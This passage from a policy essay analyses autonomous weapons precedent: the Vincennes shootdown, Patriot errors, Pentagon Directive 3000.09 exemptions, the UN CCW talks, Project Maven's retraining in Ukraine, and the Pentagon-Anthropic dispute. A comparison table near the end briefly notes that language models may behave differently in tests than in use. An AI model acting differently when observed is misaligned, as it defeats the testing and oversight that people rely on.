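The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. According to Fogarty, Carlson considered the aircraft's course relative to his own ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals, and precedent. Two of his crew identified the aircraft as a scheduled airliner and recalled telling the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing this.

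Cox goes further and writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner, but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture. Fogarty's version is narrower, since an aircraft that is no threat to one ship can still threaten another. In both versions, a crew with less advanced equipment reached the better judgement, but that crew was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at them. Two crews judged the same aircraft differently, so it is too simple to conclude from this accident that people are worse than machines at judging aircraft.

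### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not explain why the crew had reported a descent, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who has decided what is happening unconsciously rejects or misreads information that does not fit. On this theory, the tactical information coordinator became convinced that the aircraft was an attacking F-14 and then reported the dive he expected.

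Fogarty used the phrase "scenario fulfillment" in his report of 28 July 1988, drawing on the medical experts' conclusions. Crist's endorsement of 5 August quoted the experts, who called it a "concept", so they may have taken it from earlier work. It is unclear who coined the phrase.

The theory fits the order of events, because the false reports of a descent came after the F-14 report. But *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a Navy medical team that thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would misread data the same way. The quotation comes from Rogers's memoir, and Roberts identifies the team as the one that had advised Fogarty.

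This objection is weaker if the five did not reach their conclusions independently. The coordinator was announcing the descent over a shared voice channel, and one person who recalled a drop in altitude had no altitude display and had heard about it from others. Another remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. One person's mistake, repeated aloud and mixed with later memories, could account for much of the agreement. It would not explain the first mistake. Fogarty also suggested a simpler cause for that mistake, which is that the coordinator might have confused the aircraft's range, which was falling, with its altitude.

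Roberts also describes how the theory came to be treated as a finding. In October 1988 five psychologists, relying on the official report and its endorsements, told Congress that failures of judgement under stress had clearly contributed to the accident. Congress then authorised a research programme on decisions under stress, and studies from that programme cited the Vincennes as an example of how stress affects decisions, although there was no new evidence about the crew.

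### Displays and track numbers

Even if the crew misread good data, the ship's displays made the data easy to misread. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show an aircraft's altitude. Smaller displays showed it, but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Jeffrey Ding reports in *Machine Failing* that operators had to determine this by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper.

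In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had asked for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of the system, and he told Ding that he had screamed at his boss over the issue. By his account, RCA sent the Navy a software requirements document, and the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours.

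Jaffe's recollections date from long after the accident, so hindsight may have shaped them. Ding's other main source, a critical review of Aegis testing by the General Accounting Office, is less open to this objection. The office published the review three weeks after the accident, but it had finished the interviews for it in March 1988, before the accident. It found that crews in the tests could often guess when a threat would come and from where.

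The official inquiry also partly supports the design explanation. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, which does not rule out a poor design, and recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder instrument follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

A second design explanation concerns track numbers, the labels that ships use to discuss the same aircraft. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers, reconstructs a possible mix-up:

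1. The Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474, while USS Sides reported it as 4131.
2. Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to the same aircraft and kept 4131. It did not alert its operators to the change.
3. Another ship gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending.
4. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the old number and reported a fast, descending aircraft.

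The tapes support part of this. They show that Aegis changed the number, that a British ship then reported a friendly aircraft as 4474, and that someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. That aircraft was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to the speed some of the crew remembered for the airliner.

The timing is a problem for the theory. Aegis dropped the second 4474 from its records 40 seconds after the operator looked at it. Fogarty estimated that the height reports to Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, so the later reports of a continuing descent probably did not come from that track. A few operators recalled the aircraft descending at 20 miles, which fits the mix-up better. Fogarty denied that two aircraft had shared a number on the data link at the same time, but an operator could still have used an old number that now belonged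 to another aircraft. Rogers had an obvious interest in this explanation, though he told Dotterway that it was only a small part of what had happened.

If the mix-up occurred, it complicates the claim that the machine was right and the crew was wrong. Aegis matched the two tracks correctly but did not alert the crew to the new number, which could have led someone to ask about the wrong aircraft without realizing it.

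### The decisions that put the ship there

Cox points to events before Flight 655 took off. The secretary of defence had sent the Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, over the objection of the Navy's most senior officer. Rogers repeatedly asked to do more than provide air defence. On the morning of 3 July he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station. A superior ordered him back, but he turned round again when the helicopter reported gunfire. The Vincennes then followed the gunboats into Iranian waters and opened fire. Less had given permission to fire without knowing where the ship was.

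Fogarty's account is more favorable to Rogers. It describes an order to go north and investigate the gunboats. The rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into Iranian waters if it remained an immediate threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. Cox replies that the boats were not attacking merchant ships and that the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning. Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

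Whoever was to blame, these decisions help explain why an ordinary flight looked like part of an attack, but not why the crew misread its altitude. This explanation and the ones about stress and design could therefore all be partly right.

It was reasonable to send an Aegis cruiser, because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on the coast and Crowe considered Aegis the Navy's best defence against them. But the skies over the Gulf were crowded with airliners, and Fogarty noted that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean. The ship had also missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the Gulf. In another exercise, near the Philippines, its crew had picked out attacking aircraft among other traffic, but mostly by relying on an encrypted signal that friendly military aircraft send. This was poor practice for recognising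 an Iranian airliner, which would not send that signal.

### Would a fully automatic system have held fire?

Nobody can say whether an automatic system would have fired on Flight 655 without knowing which rules it would have followed. The inquiry published one of the ship's automatic identification rules, which labelled certain unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 was far too low and slow to meet this rule, and so was an F-14 on patrol, which typically flew at 350 to 400 knots. A system that fired only under this rule would not have shot down the airliner, but it also would not have responded to the kind of attack Rogers feared. Details of other settings were withheld from the public report.

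If programmers had instead automated the plan the ship announced to Less, which was to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, the missiles would have left about a minute and a half earlier. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because he wanted more evidence, so on this point human judgement delayed the mistake.

The result would also have depended on the information the system used. If it had accepted labels from the crew, it would have received the false F-14 label by 06:50. With only its own sensors, it would have had the correct height and transponder code, but neither proves that an aircraft is civilian. Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III codes and sometimes followed airline routes, so if a rule had spared every aircraft with such a code, an attacker could easily have passed as civilian by sending one.

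The most important missing numbers are how often the automatic system would shoot at airliners and let attackers through. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. If each of these flights passed within a system's range once, and the system mistook one airliner in 10,000 for an attacker, it would shoot down an airliner about every six weeks. Replaying recorded flights and practice attacks through the proposed rules could give a first estimate of both error rates. Fogarty suggested a similar test for crews, in which some of the target drones in missile exercises would fly like airliners.

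The comparison also requires a failure rate for people, because one terrible mistake cannot establish that they were worse at the task than a machine that had never been used for it. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges went to airliners. This suggests that crews usually recognised airliners without trouble, although it does not show how many airliners came close enough to cause concern.

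### What the case can be a precedent for

A person decided to shoot down Flight 655, so the case is weak evidence about weapons that fire without supervision. Critics who cite it as an example of a machine killing civilians by itself are wrong about what happened. It also doesn't support the argument from supporters of automation that Aegis would have done better alone, because a system can measure an aircraft's movements accurately and still misidentify it.

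The accident is better evidence about how people use a machine's data under stress, but it does not support a general rule to trust the machine more or less. When a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the computer had wrongly labelled it a missile and the crew believed the label. On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but the crew acted on a false report. More trust in the data might have helped the Vincennes crew, but it would have made the Patriot crew's mistake more likely.

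The Vincennes case also shows that trust in a machine can extend to the people using it. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for agreeing to the attack, although Less had no live data link to check the ship's reports. If Cox is right about Carlson, similar confidence kept Carlson from passing a correct judgement on to Rogers. Less and Carlson both relied on the quality of the radar, but the doubtful part was what people had concluded from it.

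The accident does support more automation of some tasks. A machine could have kept the transponder instrument on the right aircraft, shown that the aircraft was climbing, and warned the crew when its track number changed. These changes address specific errors the crew made or may have made, and they leave the decision to fire with people. Giving Aegis that decision would have required evidence that it could tell an airliner from an attacking fighter, which its designers had not built it to do.

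## How accepted practice enters military policy and international rules

By the time the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy had accepted for years that its Phalanx guns could fire by themselves. Some supporters of newer weapons argue that governments which have let machines fire for decades must now let other machines fire too. But what those governments accepted is hard to establish, because much of the acceptance happened without a treaty or a public debate.

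### A standard nobody announced

In 2018 Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that the way armed forces use weapons can create norms, meaning shared understandings of what is appropriate, even if nobody writes them down. In 2021 Bode and Watts applied the idea to air defence. In their account, as engineers automated more of the work and more countries adopted such systems, people came to regard supervision as enough human control. By the time diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, a lower standard of human control was already in use, although no government had proposed it.

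Bode and Watts based this claim on their catalogue of 28 air defence systems from around the world, which records the functions each system automates. They also studied how people and machines had worked together in four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft: Aegis, Patriot, and the missile systems that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

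Bode and Watts found that in some decisions to fire, human control had become effectively meaningless. Specialists knew about the problem and armed forces had changed some procedures, but this had not led to a broader reconsideration of whether to keep automating. Bode and Watts proposed that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, poorly trained and largely cut off from headquarters, fell short on all three.

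The accident cases are good evidence that a person at the console may control very little. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed. Nobody has counted how often operators stopped a wrong shot. The catalogue is limited by its public sources, which seldom show what an operator did in a particular strike.

Neither kind of evidence is enough to show that the standard fell. That would require showing that earlier practice led officials to think a reduced role was adequate. The best support is Hawley's recollection that American officials were satisfied as long as somebody sat at the console. But the US Army also moved in the other direction after 2003, when it gave Patriot a setting that requires an operator's consent. If practice can raise the standard as well as lower it, the decline that Bode and Watts describe is a plausible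 tendency but not an established fact. A claim about a norm that policymakers never state is also hard to disprove.

### Why practice is not consent

International law sets a stricter test, under which a practice becomes binding only if states generally follow it and accept it as law. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that frequent or even habitual conduct is not enough by itself. SIPRI counted 89 countries with automatic air defences, but under this test that does not establish a general right to let machines choose targets. Secrecy further weakens the case for such a right, because governments can hardly accept or protest against conduct they do not know about.

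The same court concluded in its *Nicaragua* judgment (1986) that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defence confirms the rule. Governments often defend the Phalanx gun in a similar way, by pointing to its narrow set of targets and the crew that can switch it off. This suggests that they still think a weapon needs such a defence.

Governments also keep reaffirming human control in public. In September 2026, even Russia, which opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons, called human control an important part of complying with the law, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia added that each state should decide the forms and methods of control.

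That addition is the best reply to the claim that public statements refute Bode and Watts. Almost everyone accepts the term "human control", so the disagreement is about how much control is enough. If each state may decide this for itself, its decision will largely depend on what its armed forces are used to doing.

Neither view supports the premise that governments must accept again what they once accepted. Governments that knowingly approved only narrow defensive uses didn't approve broader ones, and if the standard slipped without a decision, they never consented to the lower standard. Past acceptance still matters somewhat, because ships' crews now depend on guns like Phalanx, and a government that uses them should explain why it objects to a rival's similar ones. These are reasons to keep Phalanx or to treat similar guns alike, but not to approve a weapon that works in different conditions.

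### The Pentagon's list of exemptions

The United States has written part of what it accepts into Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last published an update in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them. Several familiar uses are exempt from this review, though the exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and legal review.

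| Use | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a person has selected | Exempt | Exempt only if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised local defence of crewed bases and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt, unless the weapon selects people as targets | Exempt if the weapon selects only equipment |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if the weapon selects only equipment |
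| Non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as some kinds of jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

The 2023 directive closed a possible gap by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it has no autonomous mode. The restriction of targets to equipment stayed much the same. But the directive also expanded the list of exempt uses, so a supervised weapon can now defend an uncrewed boat or vehicle without a senior review.

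The original exemption was justified because waiting for approval when a missile is seconds away from a ship may kill the crew. An uncrewed boat has no crew to save, and the new line doesn't repeat the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The boat may still be worth defending because it is expensive or is protecting people elsewhere, but those are different reasons, and the old exemption's safety record does not automatically carry over.

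Supervision may differ as well. A warship's crew can reach the switch even if an enemy jams the radio, but someone supervising a distant boat can't stop its gun if the link is lost. A navy could also send many uncrewed boats, including to places where it would hesitate to send a crew. The exemption is a clear case of a written exception expanding from the defence of people to the defence of machines, though these differences don't make it wrong, and its limit to equipment rules out the worst uses.

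The 2023 directive also limits how far an earlier approval can serve as a precedent. A variant of a weapon that has passed senior review needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those that officials approved. Exempt weapons have no earlier senior review to compare against, so the wording of the exemption matters more for them.

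In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego, who quoted those words, wrote to the Pentagon to warn against shorter testing and weaker safeguards. Commentators disagreed about how much needed changing. The headline of Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

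The Pentagon had not published the new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. The public therefore could not tell whether the exemptions had grown again. The order alone doesn't show whether they had, because the Pentagon could speed up deployment by hiring more reviewers and testers or by sending fewer weapons to review.

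### The UN's rolling text

Diplomats have faced the same drafting problem at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands met to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

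The chair's working draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), broadly describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of its targets, or if it only damages objects. Phalanx fits this description even though its crew adjusts the speeds at which it will fire. So do the Harpy and Patriot in automatic mode.

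A broad description helps prevent creep, because a government cannot escape the rules just by calling its weapon "automatic" or "defensive". But it also covers weapons that many governments want to keep. To address this, the draft includes a clause allowing for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, but the clause gives no criteria for exclusion. The exclusions could be limited to ship guns, or they could cover any weapons that powerful states already own.

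The draft contains limits that could form the basis of a careful exception. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in time or make it disable itself. Under the draft, states should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets.

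These measures closely match the conditions that keep Phalanx's mistaken attacks rare. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) had likewise noted a year earlier that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within limits on their targets, duration, area and surroundings. Writing those limits into the rules is a sound way to use a precedent, because the permission then comes with the conditions that justified it.

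However, the limits have no numbers. "Duration" could mean the seconds Phalanx spends firing or the nine hours a newer Harpy can search, and a "defined perimeter" could surround a ship or a city. Most of the measures also use the word "should", while the prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with the law are worded more firmly. A government that wanted to expand an existing permission could follow every heading on the list and still set much looser limits.

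### From "control" to "good faith"

Laura Varella, who monitors the talks for a women's peace organisation, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) that American diplomats refused to accept the phrase "human control" at the group's March 2026 session and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". She linked the refusal to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic a few weeks earlier. But the preference for "judgement" predates that dispute, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012.

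Whether a rule tests for good faith or for control could matter a great deal. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the crew would very likely pass a test of good faith. The crew would probably fail a test of control, which would also consider whether they had enough information and time to catch the machine's mistake. Good faith is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to punish operators, who should not be blamed for lacking information nobody gave them, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether an army has set up its weapon safely.

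Some delegations argued from precedent, objecting that "human control" does not appear in existing international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether a safeguard can meet present challenges, not whether its wording has appeared before. A new phrase can create uncertainty about existing obligations, but allowing only old phrases would keep the law from addressing dangers its drafters did not foresee.

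### What the September report kept

In July the chair circulated a draft of the final report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called the draft a sufficient basis for a treaty but wanted it to be stricter. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships.

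The ICRC made the second proposal because some objects, unlike tanks, are military only temporarily. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers, and the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. The chair's earlier drafts had included such a restriction, and the ICRC asked for its return. Established weapons mostly attack military equipment, and the two proposals together would make that practice a rule. A supporter of new weapons could object that past designs reflect the limits of old sensors, not a moral boundary. Better sensors might one day justify a different rule, but someone would have to show that they can recognise a surrendering soldier or a bus that has changed its use.

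Delegates spent much of the final session in September on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this would depend on a weapon's capability. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. This was a sensible way to prevent creep, because Aegis has both defensive and offensive uses, and an exclusion for systems with a defensive purpose might cover far more than the mode that shoots down incoming missiles.

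The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category of targets. Personnel who choose a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group, but if they give the weapon a category and it selects which objects to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. One delegation had told the United Nations meeting that adding the word "specific" might make the text more precise. The distinction appears to separate the anti-radiation missile, which is fired at a radar the pilot has chosen, from the Harpy, which selects the radar itself.

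The group adopted its report by consensus, but only after major cuts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), these included the references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting, says Russian and US diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They also removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

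Dropping the requirement for predictability and reliability matters especially for arguments from existing systems. A supporter of a new weapon can cite the Phalanx gun partly because engineers can predict when it will fire. A rule that demanded predictability would have required the new weapon to be predictable too. Without that rule, supporters can more easily cite Phalanx while leaving out its predictability, which is one of the best reasons to trust it.

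The report still affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Turkey accepted it on the understanding that this did not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control, according to the same United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that weapons could still perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within a mission a person had authorised. That may reasonably describe a ship's gun. But the same wording would permit much more if "authorising a mission" meant sending a drone out to search for hours.

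### The decision of 21 November

By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement, including a majority of the CCW's members. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, put support for binding rules at around 100 countries in November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, and a majority was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

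On 21 November the CCW's members agreed to start developing rules, and they have two years to draft them. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The headline of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was accurate, because nobody has promised to adopt the rules.

The opponents removed much of the proposal in the last hours of drafting. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

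The need for consensus also affects which weapons any future rule would exempt. A country that owns a particular weapon can withhold its agreement until the others exempt it. Other countries can refuse a broad exemption in the same way, but they have more to lose if talks fail, because there will be no new rule and armed forces will continue to set the standard through what they do.

### Testing an exemption

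ARI's April 2026 proposal is a useful test of whether an exemption can stay narrow. It would require at least five seconds for a human decision but exempt defensive systems that must respond faster, so Phalanx could still shoot down missiles as it does now.

The exemption works less well for the accidents ARI uses to argue for the rule. When a Patriot battery shot down White's F/A-18 in 2003, it was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which are clearly a time-critical threat, so the exemption would probably have covered the engagement. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. The crew still approved the shot, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference.

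The rule could still prevent a future army from giving people only two seconds to approve attacks on trucks or soldiers. ARI also says that time is not enough, and that operators need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Its separate proposal to certify AI systems before the military buys them could cover weapons that are exempt from the delay. But the evidence for the five-second delay is partly indirect. One of the studies ARI cites, by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), measured how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. An officer looking at symbols on a radar display may need much longer, especially if one of the symbols is wrong.

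The phrase "time-critical" is a more serious problem, because a drone's owner could stretch it to cover an attack on a rocket crew preparing to launch. Congress could rule this out by limiting the exemption to firing on munitions already in flight towards a crewed base or vessel, while a crew supervises the weapon and expects an attack. Phalanx would still qualify, but the drone would not, because a rocket crew is not a munition in flight.

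Defences against drones would be a harder case. In November 2026 the Pentagon was trying to speed up approval for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A gun that shoots down attack drones over a base would resemble Phalanx in most of the ways that the exemption lists. It would defend people against objects, at short range and with little time to respond. But many small drones are harmless, some belong to friendly forces, and both kinds might fly near a base close to a town every day. A rule that was narrow when only missiles flew straight at ships could become broad, with no change to its wording, once drones are common.

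Patriot has the same problem. In 2003 it defended crewed positions against missiles, under supervision and during an expected attack, so it would have met nearly every condition in the tighter exemption. An exemption should therefore also require evidence that the weapon can tell its targets from the harmless and friendly objects likely to be in the area, and a new assessment when the mix of objects changes.

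Congress could also give the exemption an expiry date. Anyone who wanted to renew it would have to report how often the exempt weapons had fired, what they had hit and how often an operator had stopped them. Some figures would have to stay secret, but the committees that oversee the military could see them. The figures would also help show how much control the people supervising these weapons really have, which Bode and Watts could not determine from public sources.

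## From rule-based weapons to language models

Suppose a navy keeps the Phalanx gun, its radar and its place on the ship, but replaces the firing rules with software trained on recordings of past attacks. As before, very little else would look like an incoming missile, and the gun would still qualify for most exemptions written with Phalanx in mind. But much of the gun's record came from the old rules, which the navy would have discarded. A navy that put a language model in charge of a drone over a town would change both the software and the surroundings.

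People who argue from existing automation often assume that the new system is the same kind of system as the old one. The assumption is easy to miss because the word "AI" can refer to both.

### Written rules and learned rules

Phalanx is a rule-based system, so people wrote the rules about path and speed that determine when it fires. ARI quotes a description of the Aegis and Patriot software as if-then code of a kind "in use since the days of punch cards and vacuum tubes".

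A trained system learns its rules from data. To build one that recognises tanks, engineers collect thousands of pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "not a tank". A program with millions of adjustable numbers guesses the label of each picture, and the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to make wrong guesses less likely. Eventually the program labels most of the pictures correctly, but nobody has written down what counts as a tank. The numbers may reflect the shape of a turret, or the desert sand in most of the tank pictures.

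A language model learns in a similar way, by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The same model can summarise a report, write software or operate other programs.

ARI mainly contrasts rule-based weapons with modern AI, but a trained system can also be narrow. Horowitz described to Schneider a loitering munition with image software trained only to find Russian tanks. It checks one image after another until it finds a tank, then destroys it. Much like the Harpy, it has one task and one kind of target. The Harpy's record could help predict how such a weapon would fly and search, but not how well it would recognise tanks, because the Harpy finds radars by their signals.

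| | Phalanx | Trained tank recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its rules | Engineers | Labelled pictures | Text, then further training on tasks |
| What it can do | Fire at fast objects heading for the ship | Label images | Many tasks that people can describe in words |
| How engineers trace an error | Find the rule that applied | Alter the picture and see when the label changes | Rerun the task with changes, and read the model's written reasoning |
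| Hardest part of testing | Rare combinations of events | Places, weather and disguises missing from the training pictures | An open-ended range of tasks, and possible differences between behaviour in tests and in use |

### Tracing a failure

ARI argues that when older weapons failed, engineers could at least work out why. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 supports this, because the inquiry traced the error to a missile profile that was too broad. If a trained classifier had made the same mistake, investigators would have had no profile to read. They could have altered the recorded flight path a little at a time to see when the label changed, and then retrained the classifier. But they could not have been sure that the retrained classifier would correctly label flight paths they hadn't tested.

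The contrast is less sharp than ARI suggests. People wrote Patriot's rules, yet investigators never publicly settled what produced the false missile track before the F/A-18 shootdown. Littlewood and Strigini also warned in 1993 that ordinary software can pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

Once trained, an image recogniser normally gives the same label to the same picture every time, although ARI also describes neural networks, the usual form of trained system, as not deterministic. One of ARI's warnings depends on this repeatability, because an enemy can work out how to fool a system whose answers are repeatable. In one demonstration, researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and image software read it as a speed limit sign. Language models are often less repeatable because many products choose each word partly at random. A model that passes a test once may therefore fail it the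 next time.

The more important difference is that engineers can list in advance the speeds and paths that will make Phalanx fire, but nobody can write a comparable list of the pictures that an image recogniser will label "tank", let alone of the situations in which a language model will recommend an attack.

### Project Maven in Ukraine

ARI's main example of a trained system failing in new conditions comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video. ARI says Maven's image software was trained on data from the American campaign in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use for monitoring refugees, so the Americans added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

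ARI dates the episode only to the start of the invasion, in February 2022, four years before its report. It cites CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*, a podcast interview with a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. Manson gave a somewhat different account on another podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), published a day later. That account is set in an American targeting cell, where the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". Staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software may have served both purposes, but in both accounts it did badly in unfamiliar conditions, which is the main point.

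The recovery was quick. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that by May 2022 the American unit was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These counts do not show how many locations were correct. Neither ARI nor Kraus gives an error rate for the software in Ukraine before or after the retraining, so the size of the drop is unknown.

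Maven is evidence that a trained system can fail when conditions change, and that people can sometimes adapt it within months. By contrast, nobody corrected Patriot's known tendency to mistake aircraft for missiles before the 2003 war. But retraining produces a partly new system. An overnight change that helps software find tanks in snow could make it worse at something else, and the earlier version's record cannot rule this out.

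Maven had struggled with new conditions before. Its first algorithms were trained on pictures that included wedding cakes and bridal veils. On the battlefield, they misidentified trees as people and a cloud as a school bus, as Manson recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after it had begun to help American forces in Somalia.

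A much smaller change can matter too. The Pentagon later trained Maven's algorithms on many images of Chinese ships, and they recognised Chinese destroyers in a video demonstration. But in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship. The military might accept such faults more readily at sea, where a missed shot lands in water, than in a city, where it may kill civilians. That distinction is reasonable if the area is clear of civilian ships, and it applies to both trained and rule-based weapons.

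### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the relationship with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic had reportedly asked how the military was using Claude, its language model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. The Pentagon asked AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

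Anthropic would not accept two of those purposes, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 27 February to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He said in a statement that frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but by his account it had not accepted the offer. He gave no test results in the statement. His claim about reliability applied to the models of early 2026, so later models could make it out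 of date.

The Pentagon gave a different kind of reason. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, the government argued that it distrusted the company and feared that hidden guardrails reflecting Anthropic's private view of morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. An army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order during a battle. That would justify choosing another supplier, which Amodei accepted was the Pentagon's right. But Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

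There were in fact two designations, under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. This is why two courts could reach opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin saw a conflict between the Pentagon's supposed fear of sabotage and its continued efforts to work with the company.
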